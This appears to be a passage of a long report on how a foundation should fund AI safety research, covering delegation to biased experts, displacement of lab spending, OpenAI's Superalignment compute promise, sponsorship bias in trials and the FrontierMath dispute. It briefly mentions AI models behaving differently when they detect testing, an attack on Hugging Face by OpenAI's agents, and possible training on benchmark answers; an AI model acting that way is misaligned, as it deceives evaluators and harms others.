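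That limit is high because the foundation knows so little. Delegating is better than deciding alone as long as the bias is smaller than the standard deviation of the funder's uncertainty, which is roughly the size of its typical error. If outside reviewers could narrow the range to between $1 million and $3.5 million, the foundation should accept only half as much bias, about $720,000.

### Asking for advice instead

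In the model, asking the expert for the right amount and then deciding for itself works worse for the foundation than delegating the decision, although it sounds safer. An expert who expects the foundation to follow her advice will add her bias to the figure, and if the foundation subtracts the bias, she will exaggerate more. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) showed that the expert ends up reporting only which of several ranges the right amount lies in.

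If the bias is 0.1, the expert wants to spend $500,000 too much. Under the formulas in Jain and Roy's *Designing Public Information for Strategic Advice* (2026), the most informative conversation then has only two messages, "below $1.5 million" and "above $1.5 million". The foundation spends the midpoint of the range the expert reports, which is either $750,000 or $3.25 million. An expert who knows that the right amount is exactly $1.5 million would like to spend $2 million, which is halfway between those two amounts, so she has no reason to prefer either message. If the dividing line were anywhere else, an expert near it would gain by sending the wrong message.

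The right amount falls in the lower range 30% of the time and in the upper range 70% of the time. Within a range of length ℓ, the average loss is ℓ²/12, so the overall loss is

0.3 × 0.3²/12 + 0.7 × 0.7²/12 ≈ 0.031

The foundation loses 0.083 if it decides alone, 0.031 if it takes advice and 0.01 if it delegates. In dollars, its typical error falls from $1.4 million to about $880,000 with advice and to $500,000 with delegation.

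The same ranking holds for any bias small enough for advice to be informative. With n possible messages, the loss from taking advice is

1/(12n²) + (n² − 1)b²/3

When there are at least two messages, the second term is at least b². The loss from delegating is only b², so delegating is always better than asking for advice. Once the bias reaches 0.25, the expert's advice is worthless, but delegating to her is still better than guessing until the bias reaches 0.29. *Transfer of Authority within Bureaucracy* attributes the general result, that delegation beats advice whenever advice is informative, to Dessein's *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (2002).

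But many grants are yes-or-no decisions, for which advice can work as well as delegation. In *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation*, Li (2013) modelled a committee that relies on a reviewer who benefits personally if a certain project wins funding. If his bias is small, the committee follows his recommendation and funds the project in exactly the cases where he would have. If his bias is too large, the committee ignores him. A foundation that asks a lab about one project at a time therefore loses nothing in this model by keeping the final decision. Advice can also beat delegation when the expert has yet to do the research, because an expert who must persuade the funder has a reason to study what the funder cares about.

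A funder can also delegate to an intermediary, and Dessein identified cases in which this works best. Suppose the lab's bias is 0.25, so the foundation would learn nothing by asking it. The lab would still tell something useful to an intermediary with half that bias, whose view is closer to its own. If the intermediary then decides, the formulas above give the foundation an average loss of about 0.052, compared with 0.063 if the lab decides. *Transfer of Authority within Bureaucracy* instead describes a minister who keeps the decision and hears the expert's advice through an official with the opposite bias. Because the official filters the advice, the expert has less to gain from exaggerating. For some levels of disagreement, this also beats delegating to the expert.

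### Comparing a lab with an independent expert

The standard model assumes that the expert is always right about θ. It therefore cannot compare a well-informed lab with an outsider who knows less but is also less biased. The comparison below extends the model, with numbers invented for illustration. If an expert's estimates have a random error with standard deviation σ, unrelated to her bias, the average loss from delegating to her is

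b² + σ²

| Expert | Bias (b) | Error (σ) | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lab | 0.2 | 0 | 0.04 |
| Well-informed independent expert | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.025 |
| Less informed independent expert | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.0425 |

The lab overspends by $1 million every time. The well-informed independent expert overspends by only $250,000 on average, and she is the better choice even though her estimates are typically wrong by $750,000. If her typical error rises to $1 million, the lab becomes a slightly better choice.

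These numbers favour the lab because they include no error on its part. In Chen and colleagues' experiment with automated researchers, experienced people often could not predict which safety methods would work. If the lab's error were 0.1, its loss would be 0.05, and even the less informed outsider would do better.

The foundation would also be unsure how biased the lab is, so the expected loss from bias is the square of b's average plus b's variance. Suppose the foundation thinks the lab's bias is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.3. The average is still 0.2, but the expected loss is 0.05 instead of 0.04. An expert who is as likely to overspend as to underspend, with an average bias of zero, can still be a poor choice.

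A lab's bias may also change from one decision to the next. Jain and Roy study a regional manager who wants a bigger factory than headquarters does, especially when the sales forecast is good, so her reports are least credible when the outlook is best. A lab might likewise choose fairly in nine cases out of ten but be badly biased in the tenth, when a project threatens a product launch. If its bias in that one case were 0.6, the average loss would be 0.036, almost as much as from a constant bias of 0.2. A funder who checked only a few of the lab's decisions could easily miss this bias.

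### Expertise and bias in medical research

Li measured this trade-off at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), where committees of working scientists score grant applications. She linked almost 100,000 applications to the reviewers who were present. She counted a reviewer as related to an applicant if the reviewer had cited the applicant's work in the previous five years.

Good scientists get more citations, so a simple comparison would have mixed the effect of relatedness with the effect of quality. Li instead compared applicants at the same meeting whom the same number of reviewers had cited. These applicants differed in how many of those reviewers were permanent committee members, who have more influence than temporary ones.

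Each additional related permanent member raised an applicant's chance of funding by 3.1%, about as much as a quarter of a standard deviation increase in quality would. But reviewers were better at recognising good research in their own area. Li estimated in 2013 that removing the influence of these relationships would lower the quality of the research NIH funds by 2% to 3%, as measured by later publications and citations. In the published version, *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation* (2017), she concluded more cautiously that the benefits of expertise "weakly dominate" the costs of bias.

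The NIH reviewers favoured their own fields, but they did not work for a company whose revenue depended on the findings. Each also sat on a committee with at least 24 other people, who could outvote a biased colleague. A lab that controls the foundation's whole budget has more at stake and nobody to outvote it. Li's results are a good argument for including lab researchers on a review panel, but a much weaker one for letting a lab decide alone.

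### Different goals and repeated grants

In the model, the expert and the funder disagree about how much to spend, but both want to spend more when the research is more valuable. This may be false for research into a lab's own failures. Such research is most valuable when it would expose a serious flaw, and the lab may want it least then. If the lab preferred 1 − θ instead of θ + b, the foundation's average loss from delegating would be 1/3, four times its loss from guessing, because the lab would use its expertise to avoid the most valuable projects.

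A lab's goals can differ from a funder's without the lab acting in bad faith. Its managers may believe the world is safer if their company stays ahead, and choose safety projects that also help it build better models. A funder who thinks AI development should slow down would disagree with them about the purpose of the research, and better information would not settle that disagreement.

Bias can also do more damage when a funder makes grants repeatedly. In *When the Experts Are Biased*, Love quotes Li's warning that scientists who expect a funder to be biased against their field may put less effort into their research and applications. If a lab kept rejecting studies of deceptive models, researchers might stop proposing them. The lab could then truthfully report that it had received few good applications on the subject.

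A lab that wants another grant has a reason to behave well, but it may do so only while the grants are small. Good behaviour with a $500,000 grant is weak evidence that the lab would behave well with $10 million.

### Choosing an expert without being one

The foundation does not know the bias or error of any real candidate, so it cannot put numbers into these formulas. In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) asked how a novice can reasonably choose between experts who disagree. Plato's Socrates had already wondered whether a man could tell a real doctor from someone pretending to be one.

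Goldman compared the novice to a juror who did not see the crime. The juror can still find out whether each witness was at the scene and has good eyesight. The foundation can likewise check whether a grant-maker has run experiments like those she would judge, and whether she has seen any of the labs' unpublished results.

Goldman considered five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, appraisals of the experts (including their credentials), their interests and their track records. Arguments and credentials will not help the foundation much, because both the labs and the better independent groups have many articulate people with good credentials.

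Track records are more useful, provided the foundation looks for results that a novice can check, because it cannot judge whether a past grant produced good research. It could ask each candidate to predict which of ten published findings another team will replicate within a year, and count the correct answers. It could also look for past grants that led to work critical of the grant-maker or its donors. A grant-maker with several of these has shown some willingness to act against its own interests.

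Disclosures of lab shares and job negotiations show the likely direction of a bias but not its size. Knowing the direction is still useful, because a lab employee who recommends a study that could delay her company's next product is more convincing than one who recommends a study that could improve it. Jain and Roy cite research in which advice improves when the expert's bias stays hidden. But that finding is about advice, and a funder that delegates bears the full effect of a bias it does not know about.

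Agreement between experts is harder to interpret. Goldman warned novices against simply counting the experts on each side, partly because some may just be repeating others' views. Coady (2023), in *When experts disagree*, agrees that counting is often a bad idea but rejects the principle behind Goldman's argument, roughly that an opinion adds nothing if its holder would have followed another expert anyway. The foundation can avoid much of this dispute by looking for agreement between experts whose interests conflict. For example, OpenAI has reason to want the foundation's money to go to a lab, and ARM Fund has reason to want it to go to outsiders, but both think outsiders should do some of the research. The foundation can trust that conclusion more than either organisation's opinion of itself.

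These checks also take some expertise. A novice may not know which predictions were difficult, or that two apparently independent experts trained under the same mentor. The foundation could do every check carefully and still choose badly, so it also needs to limit the damage from a bad choice.

### Limits on the delegate's discretion

Ball and Gao credit Holmström with proving that, in the standard model, the funder should let the expert choose freely within a fixed range. If the expert always wants to spend too much, the funder should set a cap. If the lab's bias is 0.2, the best cap is 0.8, or $4 million. The lab still spends as much as it likes whenever the right amount is below $3 million. When the right amount is between $3 million and $5 million, the lab spends $4 million, the average of the right amounts in that range.

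Jain and Roy give the loss with the best cap as b² − 4b³/3, for a bias b of up to 0.5. The table compares this loss with the alternatives. If the funder decides alone, the loss is 0.083 in every row.

| Expert's bias | Loss with advice | Loss with full delegation | Loss with the best cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.016 | 0.0025 | 0.0023 |
| 0.1 | 0.031 | 0.010 | 0.0087 |
| 0.2 | 0.061 | 0.040 | 0.029 |
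| 0.3 | 0.083 | 0.090 | 0.054 |
| 0.5 | 0.083 | 0.25 | 0.083 |

A cap makes little difference when the expert is nearly unbiased, but it makes delegation worthwhile up to a bias of 0.5 instead of 0.29. It also works fairly well if the foundation misjudges the bias. If the lab's bias was 0.2 but the foundation thought it was 0.1 and set the cap at $4.5 million, it would lose 0.031, compared with 0.029 under the best cap.

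*Optimal delegation* (Alonso and Matouschek, 2008) showed that a single range of permitted choices is the best limit when the two sides' preferences are sufficiently aligned, but it is not always best. If a lab's bias depends on the subject, the foundation could exclude certain uses of the money. For example, it could let the lab choose among interpretability projects but give another grant-maker the decisions about research on the lab's own products. It could also forbid spending on training more capable models. The foundation can set these limits without measuring the bias, as long as it can identify the subjects on which the lab has most to lose.

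Setting these limits in advance is different from keeping a veto over each project. Dessein found that a veto usually makes the funder worse off unless the conflict of interest is extreme. A foundation that cannot judge proposals would often veto the wrong ones, and the delegate might start proposing whatever looked safe to a novice.

Strict limits can also discourage the delegate from doing any work. Aghion and Tirole's *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* argues that giving an agent more authority encourages initiative but reduces the principal's control. In Ball and Gao's model, the agent must work to learn the right answer, and the principal may do best to forbid the choice the agent would make if he learned nothing. For example, a lazy grant-maker might split the money equally among the best-known groups, so the foundation could rule that out.

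Ball and Gao also found that a slightly biased agent can be better for the funder than an unbiased one. The choice an unbiased agent would make without learning anything is also the funder's best guess, so forbidding it hurts them both. If the agent is slightly biased, the two choices differ, and forbidding the agent's choice hurts the funder less. This holds only for small biases and under some assumptions about how much effort it takes to learn.

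A funder that expects to make grants for many years does not have to give up control completely. *Relational Delegation* (Alonso and Matouschek, 2007) studies a principal who deals with a series of short-lived agents. When the agents' bias is small, the principal almost always does best by letting them decide freely up to a threshold. Outsourcing the decisions can be best only if the principal is impatient.

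The foundation must also be able to check whether the delegate kept to the limits. Its accountant could confirm that a lab spent no more than $4 million of the grant on interpretability and none on the team that trains its commercial models, but could not tell whether the lab had picked the best interpretability projects.

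## Whether money given to a lab adds safety research

Because money is fungible, a lab can spend a restricted grant exactly as promised and still do no more safety research than it had planned. Suppose a lab plans to spend $100 million of its own money on safety next year, and a foundation gives it $10 million restricted to safety. If the lab cuts its own contribution to $90 million, total safety spending is still $100 million.

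### When a restriction makes a difference

The lab might not cut its contribution by the full $10 million. It is now $10 million richer and may want to spend slightly more on everything, including safety. Let s be the share of any extra money that it would put into the purpose named in the grant, and B the amount it already planned to spend on that purpose. A restricted grant of size G then adds

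max(s × G, G − B)

If the grant is smaller than the lab's existing budget for the same purpose, the amount of research it adds depends only on s. The lab already planned to spend more than $10 million on that purpose, so the restriction doesn't change its spending, and general support would have added just as much. The restriction has an effect only when the grant is larger than the amount the lab would have chosen to spend. The table assumes that s is 10%.

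| Planned spending on the named purpose | Spending that a $10 million grant adds |
|---|---|
| $100 million | $1 million |
| $10 million | $1 million |
| $3 million | $7 million |
| Nothing | $10 million |

The foundation could therefore choose a narrow purpose on which the lab spends little, such as building deceptive models to study them. If the lab had planned to spend $3 million on this, the grant would add $7 million to that work. But the lab could then cut its other safety work by $6 million, so its total safety spending would grow by only $1 million. The grant would still be worthwhile if the foundation thought the neglected topic mattered much more than the work it replaced.

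Nobody outside a lab knows s. Anthropic estimated that safety used about 6% of its research computing in one week of July 2026, but that figure is an average, and a lab may divide its next dollar differently. If s were also 6%, the foundation's $10 million would add $600,000 of safety research. That would pay for roughly one lab researcher for a year, although the grant would appear to pay for 16.

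### Why a lab might cut back

An online argument from September 2026 gives a reason to expect an even smaller share. Safety research can be good for business, so a company that cares only about profit will fund it until another dollar of safety research earns no more than another dollar spent on making its models more capable. If somebody else pays for some of that research, the company has less reason to spend its own money on it.

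The same reasoning applies to grants that never reach a lab. Suppose a lab's commercial interests justify $100 million of safety work, and the foundation pays a university $10 million to develop safety tests that the lab would otherwise have built. The university publishes the tests, and the lab needs to spend only $90 million. If a share k of the university's work replaces work the lab would have done, the grant adds

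(1 − k) × $10 million

A test that every lab needs for its next release might have a k close to 1. Theoretical research with no commercial use would have a k of zero, so the whole $10 million would be additional. If several labs use the same published test, each may cut its own budget, and the combined cuts could exceed the grant. Those cuts would do less harm than their size suggests, because the labs would often have been duplicating one another's work.

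The second part of the argument is that visible accidents are warning signs that make companies and governments spend more on safety, as the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents did. Research that prevents such accidents also removes a reason for that spending. On this view, donors should prefer policy advocacy, ways to verify international treaties, and ambitious alignment research that would not affect today's products. The argument even suggests that preventing small accidents could do slight harm by delaying a government response. This part is much more speculative than the point about budgets because it requires a donor to predict how politicians will react to an accident. People outside the company may also suffer while the donor waits.

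### When the lab would not cut back

The argument about budgets depends on three assumptions that are each partly false: that a lab is a single decision-maker, that it cares about profit, and that it can buy as much safety research as it wants.

Some lab leaders want more safety research than profit justifies, which is compatible with the argument. So is the possibility that committed researchers do better work than the people a company would otherwise hire, because they are less likely to settle for making a model look safe. A grant that brought in such researchers could improve the research without increasing the budget, but the foundation would have trouble telling whether it had.

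A grant can't replace a lab's own spending on a project the lab would never fund. But the lab's reason for not funding the project may also lead it to refuse the grant. A lab that avoids research into its own models' deceptiveness because the results could embarrass it is unlikely to welcome $10 million to do that research. An independent group would accept the money, and the lab would have no similar work to cut in response. Labs can later start funding work they previously didn't, as Google DeepMind did with research on interactions between AI systems.

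A shortage of researchers makes grants to a lab add less research and grants to people outside it add more. Suppose the lab wants to spend $100 million on safety but can find only enough good people to spend $80 million. Another $10 million from a foundation will not help it hire unless it raises salaries and draws people away from independent groups, which adds little to the field as a whole. If the foundation instead pays people the lab would not have hired, the lab still wants more researchers than it can find and has no reason to cut its own safety spending, so the full $10 million adds research, even if the work closely resembles the lab's own.

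Managers inside a company also compete for budgets. A head of safety with $10 million in donated money that product teams cannot use may find it easier to start a project and then argue for more funding. Or the finance department may decide that safety needs less of the company's money because it now has its own donor.

American school budgets provide some evidence on whether earmarked money increases spending on its intended purpose. A federal programme called Title I gives money to school districts with many poor children, and the law requires it to add to local spending, not replace it. According to *Federal Aid and Equality of Educational Opportunity*, each Title I dollar raised spending in the average Southern district by 46 cents when the programme began. In districts with little local money to withdraw, it raised spending by nearly a dollar.

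Gordon (2003) found that when the grants later changed, local governments did not respond at first but made substantial cuts to their own contributions within three years. Using data from 2008 to 2017, *Supplanting or Supplementing?* found no systematic cut in money for day-to-day operations, but districts that barely qualified for a grant spent less on buildings. A lab could similarly keep its safety staff but buy them fewer processors. School districts answer to voters rather than investors, so these results show how earmarked money can displace the recipient's own spending, but not how much a lab would cut.

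### Evidence from subsidies to company research

Governments have subsidised company research for decades, and economists have tried to measure how companies change their own spending in response. Companies that already do a lot of research tend to win more grants, so simply comparing winners with losers can make the grants look more effective than they are.

Wallsten's *The R&D Boondoggle* studied 513 firms involved in the US Small Business Innovation Research programme in the early 1990s. Each federal agency had to spend its whole budget for the programme, so firms working in the fields of agencies with larger budgets won more awards for reasons unrelated to their own plans. Wallsten used those budgets to separate the effect of the awards from the differences between firms. Only firms listed on a stock exchange had to disclose their research spending, which left 81 for this part of the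 analysis. Each award was worth about $500,000 and reduced a firm's own research spending by about $530,000.

That estimate implies complete displacement, but it is imprecise. Wallsten's reported statistical error implies a range from about $80,000 to $980,000, so the firms may have kept spending most of their own money. He thought officials had caused the problem by choosing commercially promising projects, which firms would have paid for anyway. He also warned against asking recipients whether they needed the money, since firms hoping for another award have little reason to say they didn't.

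Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen (2019), in *The Intellectual Spoils of War?*, found the opposite. When government funding rose by 10%, companies increased their own research spending by 5% to 6%. The economists studied 26 industries in developed countries over 23 years, along with French firms from 1980 to 2015. To estimate the effect of government funding, they used the fact that wars, terrorist attacks and changes of government alter defence budgets, and that aerospace firms receive far more of the resulting research money than textile firms. For the US aerospace industry in 2002, they estimated that $3.03 billion of defence research led to $1.95 billion of extra private research, or 64 cents for every public dollar.

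They suggest several reasons why public money might attract private money. It can pay for a research facility that a company then uses for other projects, produce knowledge that helps other firms in the industry, or reach companies that cannot borrow enough. Each reason is weak for a $10 million grant to a frontier lab. The lab could already afford any facility the grant would pay for. A defence programme is also far larger than such a grant and may lead to sales to the government.

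Studies that separate small firms from large ones are more useful here. *Are Incentives for R&D Effective?* (Bronzini and Iachini, 2014) compares firms that won a subsidy with firms that missed it in a northern Italian programme that funded only proposals scoring above a cut-off. Small firms increased their investment by about the amount of the subsidy, but larger firms did not. *Do R&D Subsidies Stimulate or Displace Private R&D?* (Lach, 2002) found that subsidies in Israel greatly increased small firms' own research spending. The estimated effect for large firms was negative, but too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

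Wallsten's firms cut their own spending even though they were in a programme for small businesses, so size cannot be the whole explanation. His 81 firms could sell shares to the public, which may have made them less dependent on grants. A frontier lab today resembles a large firm with easy access to investors, and the evidence on such firms suggests a grant would add little. OpenAI in 2017 was closer to the small firms, so Hoffman's dilemma over Open Philanthropy's grant depended heavily on how badly OpenAI needed the money.

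These studies of companies all measure research or investment in general. An economist would count a grant as a success if it led an AI lab to do more research of every kind, but the foundation might not, because most of the extra work could go into making models more capable.

### OpenAI's promise of computing power

A lab can also fail to keep a promise about its safety budget when there is no outside money to displace its own spending. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (July 2023) announced a team to look for ways to control AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI said it was dedicating "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to this problem. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, led the team, which also gave grants to outside researchers.

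Critics pointed out that the promise excluded computing power OpenAI acquired later. If OpenAI's total had tripled every year, a fifth of the 2023 amount would have been less than 1% of the total by mid-2026. OpenAI also did not promise the whole amount to the Superalignment team, because it expected many teams to contribute.

*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) reported that OpenAI's safety team never received anything close to the promised 20%, according to about half a dozen people familiar with the team's work. The team got its computing power through OpenAI's ordinary budget, which managers reviewed every quarter, and those managers routinely rejected its requests for more. One of Kahn's sources said nobody had explained whether the promise meant 20% every year, 5% a year, or very little until the fourth year. In April 2026, Tech Brew summarised a New Yorker investigation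 that put the team's share at around 1% to 2%, on OpenAI's oldest hardware.

Kahn's sources were anonymous because they feared losing their jobs or their OpenAI shares, and the company did not respond to his questions. But Leike said publicly that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. He and Sutskever left in May 2024. OpenAI then disbanded the team of about 25 people and moved them to other work, with more than three years left in its four-year promise.

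The team's troubles also show how much an internal advocate can matter. Sutskever voted to dismiss Sam Altman in November 2023 and never returned to work after Altman's reinstatement. Kahn's sources said Sutskever had been the only person on the team with enough influence to win arguments over computing power. Five of them said the team's problems grew worse after he stopped working, though another said it had been short of computing power from the beginning. An earmarked grant might have helped such a team, but only if it bought computing power that managers could not reassign, because money alone would not have given the team priority for OpenAI's processors.

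No outsider could enforce the promise. OpenAI had made it to the public, so no funder could withhold payment, and nobody outside the company could check how it used its processors.

### Terms that could make a grant add research

The foundation could write the missing details into a contract. A common condition is matching, which requires the lab to add a dollar of its own for every dollar it receives. Suppose the foundation offers to pay half of a $20 million project. If the lab would not have done the project without the grant, it spends $10 million more of its own money. If it had already planned to pay for the whole project, it spends $10 million less. If it takes on the new project but closes an $8 million one to free up staff, its own spending rises by only $2 million.

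Israel's grants usually required this kind of match. If every project had been new and firms had cut nothing else, each dollar of subsidy would have brought another dollar from the company. Lach estimated that companies added an average of 41 cents in an earlier version of his study, *Do R&D Subsidies Stimulate or Displace Private R&D?* (2000). He thought some firms had received money for projects they would have done anyway, and others had closed or slowed unsubsidized projects.

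A matching grant to a lab should therefore count only spending above what the lab already planned. If the lab planned to spend $100 million, it would have to spend $110 million of its own money to receive the foundation's $10 million. A weaker condition is a spending floor, under which the lab promises to keep spending at least $100 million of its own money. Either condition would stop the lab from replacing its own money with the grant, as long as it really had planned to spend $100 million.

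A fixed floor can soon fall below what a fast-growing company would spend on safety anyway. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was more than three times its revenue for all of 2025. If its safety budget were growing at anything like that rate, a floor set at last year's budget would be far too low. A floor set as a share of research computing would keep up with growth. The contract could state that share in processor hours on current hardware for each quarter, which would have prevented the confusion over OpenAI's promise.

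These terms would also need audited accounts and an agreed definition of safety. Otherwise the lab could call ordinary product testing safety research, or keep its safety salaries steady while cutting the team's computing power. The audits should cover both salaries and computing power, and continue for several years, since Gordon found that displacement took time. The foundation could pay in instalments after each audit. An auditor still cannot know what the lab would have spent without the grant, but a budget the lab approved before it heard about the money would be a good guide.

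The foundation could also test whether its money makes a difference. Wallsten supports a proposal by the economist Adam Jaffe to choose some grants at random and compare what happens to funded and unfunded projects. The foundation could ask a lab to list ten safety projects of similar merit that it did not plan to pay for itself, fund five chosen at random and see how many of the other five went ahead anyway. If most of them did, the lab probably did not need the money. Ten projects would give only a rough answer, and a lab that knew about the test could delay the other five.

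OpenAI's 2023 promise is the best-known case of a frontier lab setting something like a spending floor for safety, but no contract or audit backed it. Anthropic has let METR's evaluators examine its safety work from the inside, which is in some ways a larger concession, but their task is to assess risks, not to check the budget. The foundation should ask any lab that wants its money to show a contract in which the lab accepted a matching requirement, a spending floor or audited safety accounts.

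A funder offering $10 million would have little bargaining power, because a lab with billions of dollars in revenue has little reason to open its accounts for that amount. A group of large funders would have a better chance. If the lab readily agreed to a spending floor, the most likely explanation is that it already planned to spend more than the floor required.

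## Whether the source of the money changes what research finds

A grant can add research to a lab's plans and still give the funder a misleading answer. The $2 million proposal, for example, would study whether AI models behave better when they can tell they are being tested. A lab that feared the answer could decline the study, run it only on tests where its own model does well, or run it fairly and withhold a bad result. Whoever pays may therefore influence which questions researchers ask, what results they get and which ones they publish.

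### Results in drug trials

No large study seems to have compared AI safety findings by funding source. The best measurements come from medicine, where companies have long paid for trials of their own products and most trial reports declare their funding.

Andreas Lundh and four colleagues reviewed 75 papers in Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, updated in 2017. The papers compared company-sponsored studies of drugs or medical devices with studies that had other sponsors. They covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*. The reviewers combined the comparisons into risk ratios, where 1.27 means that an outcome was 27% more common among the sponsored studies.

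| Outcome | Risk ratio | 95% confidence interval | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results favour the product's effectiveness | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 | 25 |
| Overall conclusions favour the product | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 | 29 |
| Results on harms favour the product | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 | 4 |
| Conclusions agree with the results | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 | 6 |

If half of unsponsored studies found that a product worked, a ratio of 1.27 would mean that about 64% of sponsored studies did. Sponsored studies were also less likely to have conclusions that matched their results, so a funder should read a sponsored study's results before its summary.

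An AI safety test is more like a study of a drug's side effects than a study of whether the drug works, and the medical evidence on sponsorship is weakest for side effects. Only four papers compared the results of sponsored and other studies on harms. Their combined estimate is so uncertain that sponsored studies could be anywhere from a third less likely to nearly three times as likely as other studies to favour the product.

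Poor methods do not seem to explain the gap in effectiveness. The reviewers found no difference between sponsored and other studies in how well they assigned patients at random, kept track of them or reported their planned outcomes. Sponsored studies were better at blinding (keeping people from knowing which patients get which treatment). The reviewers concluded that there is an industry bias that standard checks of study quality cannot explain.

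A well-run trial can still favour its sponsor if it is designed around a convenient question, and an outside statistician could check every calculation without finding anything wrong. A company might compare its drug with a placebo when doctors want to know whether it beats the best rival, or give patients the rival drug in too low a dose. An AI lab could likewise choose honesty tests that resemble its model's training data, so that the model would do unusually well.

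Part of the gap may reflect real differences between the drugs tested. If a company pays only for trials of drugs that already look promising, more of its trials will succeed and their results will be true. Because sponsors aren't randomly assigned to trials, the review cannot separate this effect from the effects of companies choosing questions that favor their drugs or leaving failed trials unpublished.

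Companies also differ in how much they control the studies they pay for. Lundh, Krogsbøll and Gøtzsche (2012), in *Sponsors’ participation in conduct and reporting of industry trials*, examined 69 industry-sponsored trials that *The Lancet* published in 2008 and 2009. Academic authors entered the data without the sponsor or a contractor in only one of them. Another 12 trials from the same two years had industry money but seemed to be run independently. The Health Effects Institute has shown that such independence can last for decades, with a regulator paying half the costs. For the foundation, who holds the data may matter as much as the source of the money.

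### Which questions companies and universities study

For AI, the choice of questions is easier to measure than bias in the results, because anyone can count published papers. For *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss and three colleagues collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, written at five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. They used a keyword search and then an OpenAI language model to pick out 1,178 papers on safety and reliability. They split the credit for papers from several institutions in proportion to the number of authors from each.

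Safety and reliability made up 16% of the companies' papers and 12% of the universities'. The companies concentrated on alignment and testing models before release, while universities produced most of the influential work on ethics and bias.

Strauss and colleagues were most concerned about harm from AI products already in use. They searched titles and abstracts for words connected with subjects such as misinformation, medicine and persuasion, and found them in 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers. Universities neglected these subjects too, so the difference between the two groups is small. Larger differences appear when their counts for single subjects are divided by each group's total output:

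| Subject | Company papers per 1,000 | University papers per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | 5 | 15 |
| Finance | 6 | 10 |
| Effects on users' behaviour, such as persuasion and sycophancy | 4 | 4 |
| Accuracy, such as invented facts and coding errors | 16 | 8 |

The companies wrote about accuracy twice as often as universities did, and about misinformation a third as often. This fits the argument that labs prefer research that improves their products, since customers want accurate answers. But the companies studied persuasion and sycophancy about as often as universities did, even though such research can embarrass them. That last comparison is based on only about six company papers and 16 university papers, and a keyword search misses papers that use other words.

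Strauss and colleagues attribute the companies' choices to commercial incentives, but also to a belief in the labs that the greatest danger comes from the models themselves. A lab whose leaders fear losing control of AI would study alignment first even without commercial incentives. A funder who shares that fear might welcome this choice, and be more worried that Delaney and colleagues found almost no lab papers on building deliberately deceptive models to study them.

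### Undisclosed ties in social media research

Several of the same companies also run social media platforms, and researchers have studied their influence on academics more closely in that field. In *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026) examined 295 papers from *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and their sister journals. They searched public records to find out which of the 1,210 authors had worked for Meta, X, Google or Microsoft, taken their money or written papers with their employees. They counted only ties from the period each journal's disclosure rules cover, which is three to five years.

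By this measure, 49% of the papers had a tie to industry, but a reader could have found one in only 20% of them. Among the 227 papers whose authors declared no competing interests, 42% had a tie. About a third of the papers with an academic editor had an editor with industry ties, and none of the published papers disclosed this.

The definition is broad enough to count a scientist who wrote a paper with a Microsoft employee two years ago, even if her new study is about Facebook, so the 49% does not mean that companies paid for half the research. But Bak-Coleman and colleagues checked the editors' CVs and found that public records had captured only 14% of the years in which a company had funded the editors. The records probably missed many of the authors' ties too. Two of the four researchers disclose small ties of their own, including conference accommodation that Google or Meta paid for.

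The ties were most common in research on how people share misinformation, which often tested who passes on false headlines, and rare in research on how the platforms themselves work. Research on users' choices threatens a company less than research on its product's design.

Bak-Coleman and colleagues could not tell whether companies had changed what scientists wanted to study or had supported scientists who already preferred subjects convenient to the companies. Supporting such scientists can shift a field's research without any dishonesty. Suppose ten scientists study users and ten study platforms, and a company gives the first ten enough money to do twice as much work. Two-thirds of the new papers will then be about users, though nobody has changed a view or a result. A foundation that reads only the individual papers would not notice the shift.

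Open partnerships with a company can limit researchers too. In 2020, Facebook (now Meta) let 17 outside academics study how its platforms affected that year's American election. The academics took no pay from the company and had the final say over their papers. In one experiment, they showed some users posts in chronological order instead of their normal feeds, and after three months they found no significant change in political polarisation.

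Michael Wagner, a communications researcher who observed the project from outside, judged the research trustworthy in *Independence by permission* (2023), but he thought the project was a bad model for later ones because the academics depended on Meta. Meta's employees handled the raw data and knew far more than the academics about what data existed. Researchers who don't know what data exists can report their findings honestly and still miss the questions they should have asked. Outsiders who study a lab's unreleased models face the same problem.

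### FrontierMath

The best-known funding dispute in AI testing concerned mathematics, not safety. In November 2024, the research group Epoch AI released FrontierMath, a set of unpublished problems. Leading models solved fewer than 2% of them. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its new o3 model had solved about 25%. Epoch AI disclosed only then that OpenAI had supported the benchmark.

OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and their solutions. Epoch AI said its contract had prevented it from revealing this earlier, and some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about OpenAI's role. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train its models on the problems. Epoch AI admitted it should have pressed harder for the right to tell its contributors.

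Afterwards, Epoch AI explained publicly what OpenAI owned and could see, and arranged to keep back the solutions to 50 problems. Such a set makes cheating detectable. If the problems are equally hard, a model that has not trained on the solutions should score about the same on both sets. But 50 problems are not many. For a model that solves 25% of them, the standard error is

√(0.25 × 0.75 ÷ 50) ≈ 6 percentage points

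so a gap of up to about 12 points could easily be chance.

In April 2025, Epoch AI tested the version of o3 that OpenAI had released, and it scored about 10%. This was lower than the score from OpenAI's December test, but that isn't evidence that OpenAI trained on the answers, because the released model was a different version and the two tests used different problems and probably different amounts of computing power. The case shows that a funder can gain access that would make a result untrustworthy and keep this from the people doing the work, but it doesn't show that the funder changed the result.

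A lab paying for a safety test would have the opposite interest, because it wants its model to look harmless. A foundation funding the test could withhold the questions from the lab until the test is over, and insist on naming every funder from the start.

### What labs publish about their own failures

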